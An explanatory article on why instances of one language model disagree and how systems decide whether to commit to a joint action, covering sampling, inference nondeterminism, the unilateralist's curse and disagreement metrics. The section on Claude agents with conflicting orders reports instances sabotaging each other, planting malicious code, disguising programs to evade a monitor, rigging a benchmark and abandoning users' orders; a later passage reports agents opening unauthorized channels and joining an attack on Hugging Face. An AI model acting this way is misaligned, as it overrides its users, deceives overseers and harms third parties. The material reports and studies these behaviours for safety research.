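# Disagreement between instances of the same AI model: when to commit to a joint action and when to refuse

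## What does it mean for instances of one model to disagree?

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer fixes during training. Anyone who has the weights can run many copies of the model at once. Each running copy is an instance. All instances have the same weights, but each has its own context, which is the text it works from. The context consists of the instance's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results that the surrounding software has added. Many companies now use these models to build agents, in which the model plans, calls tools such as a database or a payment service, reads the results and acts again.

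An operator who does not trust a single answer might ask five instances of a model whether to refund a customer. Each instance makes a proposal, which is the action it puts forward for the group to carry out. Perhaps three propose the refund, one proposes asking for a receipt, and one proposes rejecting the claim. These differences would do no harm if the operator only wanted opinions. But refunding a customer or changing a company's code is a joint action, which happens once on behalf of all the instances, including those that proposed something else.

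The system around the instances can commit, which means carrying out the joint action, or refuse, which means holding back because too few instances agree. (This is unrelated to a chatbot's refusal of an objectionable request.) A system that refuses may also escalate, passing the decision to a human or another system. In a false commit, the system carries out a wrong or harmful action, such as paying a refund to a fraudster. In a false refusal, it withholds an action that was right, such as paying a refund to an honest customer. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, and requiring more agreement generally reduces false commits but increases false refusals.

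### From weights to a proposal

A model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, write it as

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

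where z_i is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can often choose. A low temperature piles the probability onto the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. The software then has to pick. It can take the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities. An output drawn in the second way is a sample, and another draw from the same context can differ.

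Hydari and Iqbal use a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, each treated as one token, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives the probability of each step. The last column is calculated from the others as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and shows how often two instances drawing independently would choose different steps.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request | Two instances differ |
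|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

At temperature 1, the toy model clearly favors looking up the order, yet two instances disagree more than half the time, and five all agree only about one time in ten. The instances disagree because they drew different tokens from the same distribution, not because any of them malfunctioned or had information the others lacked.

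A single different token can change the rest of an instance's output, because the software appends each chosen token to the context and every later token depends on it. In an agent, it can also change what the instance does. A few tokens separate a call that looks up an order from one that escalates the case, or a database query for active customers from one for active and pending customers. The tool then returns a different result, which affects the instance's next step. Many other differences don't affect the action. Two instances that justify the same refund in different words count as agreeing here, because the group only carries out the refund.

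### Identical inputs at temperature zero

Instances that sample randomly can still agree. Suppose two instances have the same weights, context and decoding software, and their pseudo-random number generators (the algorithms that supply the "random" draws) start in the same state. If the arithmetic also comes out the same, both instances compute the same probabilities and make the same draw, so they produce the same token. Their contexts and generator states still match, so the next token also matches, as does every one after it. Hydari and Iqbal use this induction to show that a sampled run is repeatable in principle. Synchronizing the generators would be a poor way to obtain consensus, however, because five copies of one draw carry no more information than the draw itself.

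The other obvious remedy is to remove the random draw by setting the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so most software switches to greedy decoding instead. In theory, the same prompt should then give the same output every time. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) states this expectation and then tests it. Models on real servers often give different outputs anyway because of how computers add numbers.

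Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the additions can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how many other requests are in its batch. This usually changes nothing, but when the two best tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last bit can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

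In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He attributes differences in a model's output for the same prompt to changes in server load. The computations a language model needs to generate text repeat exactly if the server receives exactly the same set of requests, but the load from other users varies, and the person sending a request can neither see nor control it. He rejects the earlier explanation, common among engineers, that the differences arise because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

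Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and other splits followed later. After low-level routines were rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 texts were identical.

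The repair slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that the ordinary software finished in 26, a slowdown of about 62 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent for SGLang, another program for serving models. An operator with its own servers can accept the slowdown, but a customer of a commercial service usually cannot arrange the repair and may not even be able to set a temperature. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, no longer accepts sampling parameters, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

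The Feynman texts first diverge by describing the same place in two ways, a difference that would hardly matter to anyone deciding on an action. For temperatures above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) better shows where numerical noise is likely to matter. Across several models and types of hardware, the noise had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model was already uncertain, and a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

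*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measures how much agents' actions vary between attempts at the same question. Mehta gave agents 20 questions from HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The agents could search for documents, retrieve them and submit an answer, and each agent attempted each question five times at each temperature. The table shows the average number of distinct action sequences per question, where 1.0 means all five attempts took exactly the same steps.

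| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Llama took more than two different routes per question even at temperature 0. The documents did not change between attempts, so the variation most likely came from how the model was served. The sample was only twenty questions, so Llama's dip between temperatures 0 and 0.3 is probably due to chance. No model's accuracy moved by more than two percentage points across the three temperatures, and different routes often led to equally good answers. Whether different routes count as disagreement depends on the agent's task. For a question-answering agent, only the last step may matter, but an agent that issues credits or edits files along the way has acted at every step.

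Mehta also ran into the opposite problem, a configuration quirk that would have made a vote across runs nearly unanimous. At temperature 0.7, the service that supplied Gemini 3 Pro at first returned identical action sequences in more than 99 percent of runs. It did not fully apply the temperature unless the caller also set top-p, a cut-off that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. The runs began to vary once Mehta set top-p to 0.95.

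### Same input, different inputs, shared messages

So far the instances have been independent samples, meaning that they all received the same input and worked alone. Their proposals differ only because of random draws and differences in server arithmetic, so the split among them estimates how the model's probability is spread over the possible actions. Adding more instances makes this estimate more precise but adds no new facts about the customer or the refund.

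Instances can also disagree because their contexts differ. One may have read the customer's purchase history while another has read the fraud policy, or the operator may have told one of them to act as a critic. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, memory, prompt assembly and the available tools among the things that can differ, and they point out that a call with such differences does not really repeat the earlier one under the same conditions. Fixing the seed or the temperature will not make these instances agree, and an operator would not always want them to. If four instances propose a refund and the fifth has just read a record showing that the refund went out yesterday, the operator should listen to the fifth. Contexts can also differ by accident, as when a live database changes between one instance's query and the next.

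When instances can see each other's messages, one instance's proposal becomes part of the others' context and may shape their own proposals. Five matching votes after a discussion may therefore all trace back to one early message, and the usual statistics of voting do not apply. Mehta's analysis, for example, assumes that runs are independent for a given task, and Mehta notes that a shared database modified by earlier runs would break this assumption. By that standard, instances can influence one another through changes to shared data even if they exchange no messages.

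### How often instances split

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models break public promises in small economic games, but it also provides a fairly large count of disagreement among independent samples. The researchers told a model the rules, the action it had announced and the actions the other players had announced, and then asked what it would actually do. In three of the six games, the model chose between two options, such as volunteering or not. In the other three, it chose a whole number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to take from a shared lake. To get a stable decision, the researchers gave each model each scenario five times at temperature 1.0 and took the most common reply.

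The by-product is a table of how many of the five samples backed that reply, over roughly 750 scenarios for each model.

| Model | All five agree | Four agree | Three agree | Two or fewer agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.7% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.8% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 72.9% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.9% | 9.9% | 12.0% | 11.1% |
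| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 18.0% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.3% | 21.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.1% | 27.9% | 20.1% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 45.4% | 18.3% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.2% | 23.1% | 33.1% | 21.6% |

The nine models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unanimous in more than nine scenarios out of ten, and Llama-3.3-70B in fewer than half. Size and general ability do not explain the order, since GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, was unanimous more often than GPT-5. Unanimous samples are not necessarily right, because samples from the same weights can share a mistake. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

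Shi and colleagues also compare agreement across games and conclude that choices of a number split more than yes-or-no choices, as one would expect with six options instead of two. Their figures support this only weakly. Weighted by the number of scenarios, all five samples agreed in about 81 percent of the two-option cases and 79 percent of the number cases. The least unanimous game had only two options. In this game, the Diner's Dilemma, people who split a bill equally choose a cheap or an expensive dish. All five samples agreed in only 70 to 75 percent of its scenarios, depending on group size.

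These numbers are also inconsistent. The breakdowns by model and by game cover almost the same number of scenarios (6,799 and 6,790), so they should show about the same overall rate of unanimity, but the rate is roughly 62 percent in the first and 79 percent in the second. The appendix that contains both tables does not explain the gap. The large differences between models probably hold despite the discrepancy, especially since Mehta also found a Llama model much more variable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

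The researchers always recorded a decision, breaking ties for the most common reply by taking the smaller number or the alphabetically earlier option. As a result, in one of every six DeepSeek scenarios, at most two of the five samples supported the recorded decision. That is tolerable in a survey of how models play games, but a payment system with the same rule would send money whenever the tie-break favored sending it.

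## What happens when the instances have no rule for settling a conflict?

Some systems have no rule for combining proposals, and each instance acts on its own judgment. If five instances are handling a refund and each can issue it without asking the others, the customer gets the money as soon as one approves, even if the other four would refuse. The consensus threshold, the number of instances that must agree before the system commits, is in effect one.

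Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied this situation for people and governments in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and named the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth expects it to do more good than harm and goes ahead, so the planet cools. Even if all twenty want what is best for everyone, the country with the most favorable estimate decides the outcome. If the action is harmful, that is the country that has overestimated its value the most. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated what the item is worth.

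### The arithmetic of acting alone

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, N agents consider an action whose true value none of them knows. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the probability that at least one of them acts is

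P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five instances and p = 0.1, the probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. At least one acts in the other 41 percent of cases, so the group makes this mistake about four times as often as a single instance would. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes and error rates.

| Instances | Each wrongly approves 1% of the time | Each wrongly approves 5% | Each wrongly approves 10% |
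|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

These are shares of the harmful actions that come up, not of all actions. Right actions almost always go ahead, because one approval is enough for them too. If each of five instances wrongly rejects a right action with probability 0.1, all five reject it only once in 100,000 cases.

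The curse can arise even when agents are unselfish and have no bias toward acting. In the model, their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The better-known Condorcet jury theorem describes the opposite effect of group size. It holds that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that the members judge independently and are each right more than half the time. Under majority rule, members' errors tend to cancel out, but when any member can act alone, adding members only adds chances for someone to make a large error in favor of acting.

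By the same arithmetic, if five instances each have a veto and each wrongly rejects a right action 10 percent of the time, they will block it in 41 percent of cases. Bostrom and colleagues count this "spoiler" problem as part of the curse. Requiring more votes to act makes the group less likely to take a wrong action but more likely to block a right one.

The unilateralist's curse is milder when an action can be undone, but it does not disappear. The group still spends resources on reversing mistakes, and Bostrom and colleagues mention that agents that disagree could waste resources by repeatedly undoing each other's actions.

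### Instances that judge alike

The 41 percent figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all five instances always reached the same judgment, the group would wrongly act in 10 percent of cases, the same as one instance, because the other four would never approve anything the first had rejected. Bostrom and colleagues point out more generally that the curse disappears if all agents make the same estimate. They cite Robert Aumann's theorem that ideally rational agents cannot disagree if they start from identical prior beliefs and know each other's conclusions. Critics doubt that people ever have identical priors. Instances of one model come closer to having them, since they have the same weights, but their contexts can differ and they may not know each other's conclusions.

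When the contexts are the same, random sampling can still split the instances, and how much this matters depends on how the model's errors are spread across cases. A model might wrongly approve 10 percent of harmful refunds on average. If its chance of error is 10 percent for every harmful refund, five independent samples will include at least one approval 41 percent of the time. If it is equally likely to approve or reject one harmful refund in five, and always rejects the rest, the figure is 19 percent. If it always approves one harmful refund in ten, and never the others, the figure is 10 percent. In the last case, the extra instances don't make an approval more likely, but they are useless as a check because all five make the same mistake on the same refund.

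Agents can also have the same design but receive different information. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, consider identical agents that cannot communicate and therefore all follow the same strategy. They rely on Armstrong (2012), *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, for the result that the best shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the outcome by changing its strategy alone.

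The best shared strategy may involve deliberate randomness. In the working paper's example, each agent sees a green or red light that shows whether to act, and a green light is correct only 75 percent of the time. Suppose there are five agents, any one of which can carry out an action, red lights are just as reliable as green ones, and good and bad actions are equally common and important. If every agent acts whenever its light is green, 76 percent of the bad actions go ahead. The agents do best if each acts on a green light with a probability of about 0.43. This cuts the share of bad actions that go ahead to 43 percent, but also cuts the share of good ones from nearly 100 percent to 86 percent. A single agent with the same light would do better than the group under either strategy, carrying out 25 percent of the bad actions and 75 percent of the good ones.

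### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which agents who share a concern for the common good should reduce their willingness to act alone, or to block others alone, enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to do this.

The agents can first share their data and reasoning. This may settle the conflict, but communication takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree.

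An agent that cannot communicate can instead correct its estimate. It asks what the action would be worth if its estimate were the highest in the group, because that is when its decision matters. Careful bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason. In one worked example, the true values of possible actions and the errors in judging them both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. To make this correction, an agent has to know roughly how many others could act, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

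The remaining approach restricts what each agent does without changing its opinion, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought." The group could let one member decide, and even picking that member arbitrarily, such as by choosing the tallest, removes the bias toward acting. It could also follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each agent can try to predict the result and act on it. In the paper's simulations with five agents, a majority vote comes close to the result that perfect knowledge would give.

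Settling a conflict by vote requires deciding who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three agents able to act are in favor of acting, while almost all of the millions of people affected are against it. A vote among instances likewise leaves out the customer and the operator.

The main objection is that many advances began with people who defied the majority, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that universal conformity might not have made the past better. Their hardest example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, that the vote could include outsiders, and that the curse may have offset too much deference to authority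 in earlier centuries. The last reply weakens their case, because removing the curse would then make matters worse wherever that deference survives. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, develops the historical objection further. The 2013 version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper adds that better coordination also helps groups that society would prefer to keep divided, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

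*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly toxic drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three. On this view, the danger of letting one instance act alone depends heavily on what checks come afterwards. A refund that a human reviews before the bank pays it is much less risky than one that is paid immediately.

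Another online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, points out that the agents in the basic model are irrational, because they act on their own belief without allowing for the situation they are in. The essay accepts the mathematics and concludes that even rational agents would do far better with a majority vote. In practice, an instance of a language model may not allow for its situation unprompted, and it can hardly do so if it does not know that other instances exist.

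### Claude agents with incompatible orders

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an experiment that deliberately created a conflict of this kind. Three instances of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, had orders to rewrite the Python server software on a fourth machine, but each had to use a different new language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, watching the instances for four hours each time. It had seen similar behavior in real use.

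The instances disagreed because each had an order that it could carry out only by undoing the others' work, not because of random sampling or a misjudgment of a shared question. A majority vote would not have settled the conflict if each instance had voted for its own language.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs, and installed malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. An instance of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its Rust program as a TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. An instance of Opus 4.8 gave its own kill script a harmless name so that the others would struggle to find and stop it.

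Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group was conflicts that never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens of unresolved conflicts for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

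The 98 percent figure describes only how the conflicts ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, first won by locking out the other agents, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that Mythos-class models often succeed in locking out the other agents before resolving the conflict, and concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating. On a real server, a lockout could do lasting damage before any truce.

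In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognized that the others were following conflicting orders rather than attacking them. They left apologies in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Anthropic groups these appeals to humans with other truces, so it is unclear how often the agents handed the decision back to a person.

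Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict by holding a speed contest between the languages. In one group, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust, and it reminded itself not to appear to be choosing them for that reason. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders. The contests stopped the fighting, but the agents had made a choice that belonged to their users.

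Agents with a common goal also interfered with each other's work. In another experiment, Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game together over twelve hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few became part of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by each working in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Naming one agent as chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference, so a nominal leader may not be enough.

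### When every agent makes the same choice

Instances that all agree can also cause trouble if nothing coordinates them. If five instances each correctly decide to pay the same refund and do so, the customer receives five refunds. The model behind the unilateralist's curse doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes an action has the same effect however many agents take it.

Anthropic saw this kind of collision in an early version of the game experiment. Thirty agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch named "mvp-game-loop" (a branch is a separate working copy of the code). In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission." When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they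 could talk to each other. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Identical choices do more harm when the agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often makes sense for one agent, but it overwhelms the system when every agent does it. The agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at once.

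Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. The effect should be strongest for instances with the same weights and nearly the same context, which is usual when an operator runs several copies of a model on one decision.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unauthorized way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the agents were in contact, they did not make 700 independent decisions to join.

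## How can the gap between their proposals be measured?

Suppose a server is running out of disk space, and five instances of a model each propose a fix. Two would delete files older than 30 days, one would delete files older than 90 days, one would compress the files, and one would enlarge the storage volume. The system has to turn this split into a number to compare it with a consensus threshold.

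The simplest number is the agreement score, the share of instances that back the most common proposal. For k runs, Mehta writes it as

s = max_a (1/k) Σ_i 1[f_i = a]

where f_i is the answer of run i, and the term in brackets equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 if it is not. In other words, count the votes for each action, take the largest count and divide by k. If only identical proposals count as the same action, the 30-day deletion leads with two votes out of five, and the agreement score is 0.4.

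The agreement score ignores how the remaining votes are distributed. A three-to-two split and a three-one-one split both score 0.6, although in the first case the two dissenters agree on an alternative. Entropy, a measure from information theory, takes every group of proposals into account:

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the share of proposals in group c. Entropy is 0 bits when all instances agree and log₂ k bits when all k of them differ. In the disk example, the pair contributes 0.53 bits and the three single proposals together contribute 1.39, for a total of 1.92 out of a possible 2.32. Because the maximum grows with the number of instances, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides entropy by log k so that groups of different sizes can be compared. For the disk example, the result is 0.83.

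Another measure is the share of pairs of instances that made the same proposal. Five instances form ten pairs, and only one pair agrees (the two that proposed the 30-day deletion), so the share is 0.1. This estimates the probability that two new instances would make the same proposal.

### Which proposals count as the same action?

All three measures depend on an earlier decision about which proposals are equivalent. The table applies four possible rules to the same five proposals.

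| Proposals count as the same if they | Group sizes | Agreement score | Entropy (bits) | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match exactly | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.92 | 0.1 |
| use the same method (delete, compress, enlarge) | 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.3 |
| have the same effect on data (destroy files or keep them) | 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| serve the same goal (relieve the shortage) | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

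With a consensus threshold of 0.6, the system would refuse under the first rule and commit under the other three, even though the proposals are the same in every case. The last rule is too loose, because the instances agree only that the disk needs attention.

Grouping also leaves open what the system should carry out. Under the second rule, three instances favor deletion but disagree about the age of the files. All three would delete the files older than 90 days, while only two would delete those between 30 and 90 days old. The three votes therefore support the 90-day deletion better than the 30-day one, even though the 30-day version was the more common proposal. (The two instances that proposed 30 days might still object that the smaller deletion frees too little space.)

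Agents usually express an action as a function call, a line of structured text such as `delete_files(path="/logs", older_than=30)`. Exact matching treats this call as different from one that lists the same arguments in the opposite order. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) ignored argument order by comparing abstract syntax trees, the structures that a programming language's software builds when it reads code. They drew ten samples per request from each of eight models and checked how well the resulting entropy separated correct calls from incorrect ones. Syntax trees beat exact matching on eight of ten sets of requests, by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a syntax tree does not show that 30 days and 720 hours are the same age, so this method can still count proposals with identical effects as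 different.

Ye and colleagues also found that sampled function calls formed fewer groups than sampled answers to general-knowledge questions, with averages of 3.4 and 6.4. A model calling a function chooses from a short list in its context, so its samples have fewer ways to differ. An entropy that is normal for answers may therefore be unusually high for function calls, and a limit that an operator sets for one may not suit the other.

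### Grouping by meaning

Exact matching fails badly on free text, because two instances rarely describe the same plan in the same words. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning first and then computes the entropy of the groups. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure:

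1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, and put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other, meaning that it follows from the other.
3. Compute the entropy formula over the groups. The share p_c can be the fraction of answers in a group or, if the operator has access to the model's probabilities, the combined probability of those answers relative to the total for all the samples.

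The second step uses a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, for example, requires a probability above 0.5 in both directions. In the disk example, deleting every file older than 30 days also deletes every file older than 90 days, so the first proposal entails the second, but the second does not entail the first. A two-way test therefore keeps the proposals separate, whereas a test that accepted entailment in either direction would group them together and raise the agreement score to 0.6.

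Groups are well defined only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of these methods, includes this property in its description of them, but a classifier's judgments may not be transitive. A classifier might accept 30 days as equivalent to 45 and 45 as equivalent to 60, but not 30 as equivalent to 60. Because the software assigns answers to groups one at a time, the groups can then depend on which answer comes first.

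*Position* (2026) argues that semantic entropy and related measures are clustering methods, and that their scores can only be as good as their groups. If the classifier splits one belief into several groups, the model looks more uncertain than it is. For joint actions, splitting equivalent proposals may cause a false refusal. Merging different proposals is usually worse, because it can create a majority for an action that most instances never proposed.

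Several successors, including kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbor entropy, measure how similar answers are instead of classing them as the same or different. McCabe and colleagues note that such methods reportedly detect wrong answers better but are harder to interpret and have more settings to choose. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and lets an answer belong partly to several groups. One setting controls how similar answers must be to share a group, so the operator still has to decide whether 30 days and 90 days are close enough. Other systems ask a large language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes as more flexible than using an entailment classifier.

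When the proposals are actions, the choice of judge matters greatly. Ye and colleagues found that grouping function calls with an entailment classifier worked substantially worse than exact matching. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on pairs of agents' actions. Four large language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95 to 98 percent of the pairs, but DeBERTa-v3-large, an ordinary entailment classifier, agreed on only 41.6 percent. GPT-4.1 itself matched a manual check on about 97 percent of 30 pairs, though agreement with it does not prove that a judgment is right. Entailment classifiers are trained mainly on sentences and may rate two function calls that differ by one digit as almost identical.

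### Numbers and consequences

When proposals are numbers, the system can measure how far apart they are instead of sorting them into groups. The three deletion ages in the example (30, 30 and 90 days) have a range of 60 days and a standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, of about 35 days. Mehta divides the range by the largest value to compare how many steps different runs take. The average result was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. The same calculation gives 67 percent for the deletion ages.

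These figures leave out the instances that would compress the files or enlarge the volume, because those proposals don't specify a file age. To include them, the system needs a scale that applies to every action, such as the number of files lost. Suppose the disk holds 1,000 files, of which 400 are more than 30 days old and 100 are more than 90 days old. The five proposals would then delete 400, 400, 100, 0 and 0 files, with a standard deviation of about 205.

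On this scale, the 90-day deletion is closer to compression (a difference of 100 files) than to the 30-day deletion (a difference of 300), even though the two deletions are worded much more alike. A typing error could produce an even larger mismatch between wording and effect, since "older than 30" and "older than 300" differ by one character. Compressing the files and enlarging the volume share almost no words, but neither destroys data. Measuring consequences is harder than comparing text because the system must predict what each action would do and decide which consequences count. For example, enlarging the volume might be the most extreme of the five proposals if they are judged by cost.

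Robots offer a simpler case, because their actions are already numbers. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, use disagreement between sampled motions to decide when a robot should take a closer look. From the same image and instruction, their model samples K short sequences of movements. The score is

U = (1 / (h·|D|)) Σ_j Σ_d SD_k(A_j,d^(k))

where A_j,d^(k) is the movement that sample k proposes at step j in direction d, SD_k is the standard deviation over the K samples, h is the number of steps that the robot will execute before planning again, and D is the set of directions in which its hand can move. The calculation finds the spread of the samples for each step and direction, then averages these spreads.

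If U is at or below a threshold, the robot executes the average of the sampled motions. Above the threshold, the system enlarges the relevant part of the image and plans the motion again. Cui and colleagues used separate data to set the threshold, according to how well U predicted the improvement from enlarging the image. The system enlarged the image at about 30 percent of planning steps, and the complete system needed 1.4 to 1.6 times the computation of the original model. Success in real-world tasks rose from 46.5 to 69.0 percent, but part of that gain came from a separate change to how the model processes images.

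The score includes only changes in the position of the robot's hand, so samples that agree on the position but disagree about rotating the hand or closing the gripper would score 0. Averaging is also risky when the proposals are far apart. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, their average goes straight into it. The threshold helps to prevent this, since such a split produces a high score. Averaging makes even less sense on a server, where the mean deletion age is 50 days, which no instance proposed, and there is no average of deleting a file and compressing it.

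### Disagreement over several steps

Mehta's repeated runs showed that agents can reach the same answer by different routes. To find where the runs diverge, Mehta also compared pairs of them at each step. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of pairs that agreed fell from 0.38 at the first step to 0.27 at the second and 0.13 at the third. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was still 0.74 at the second step.

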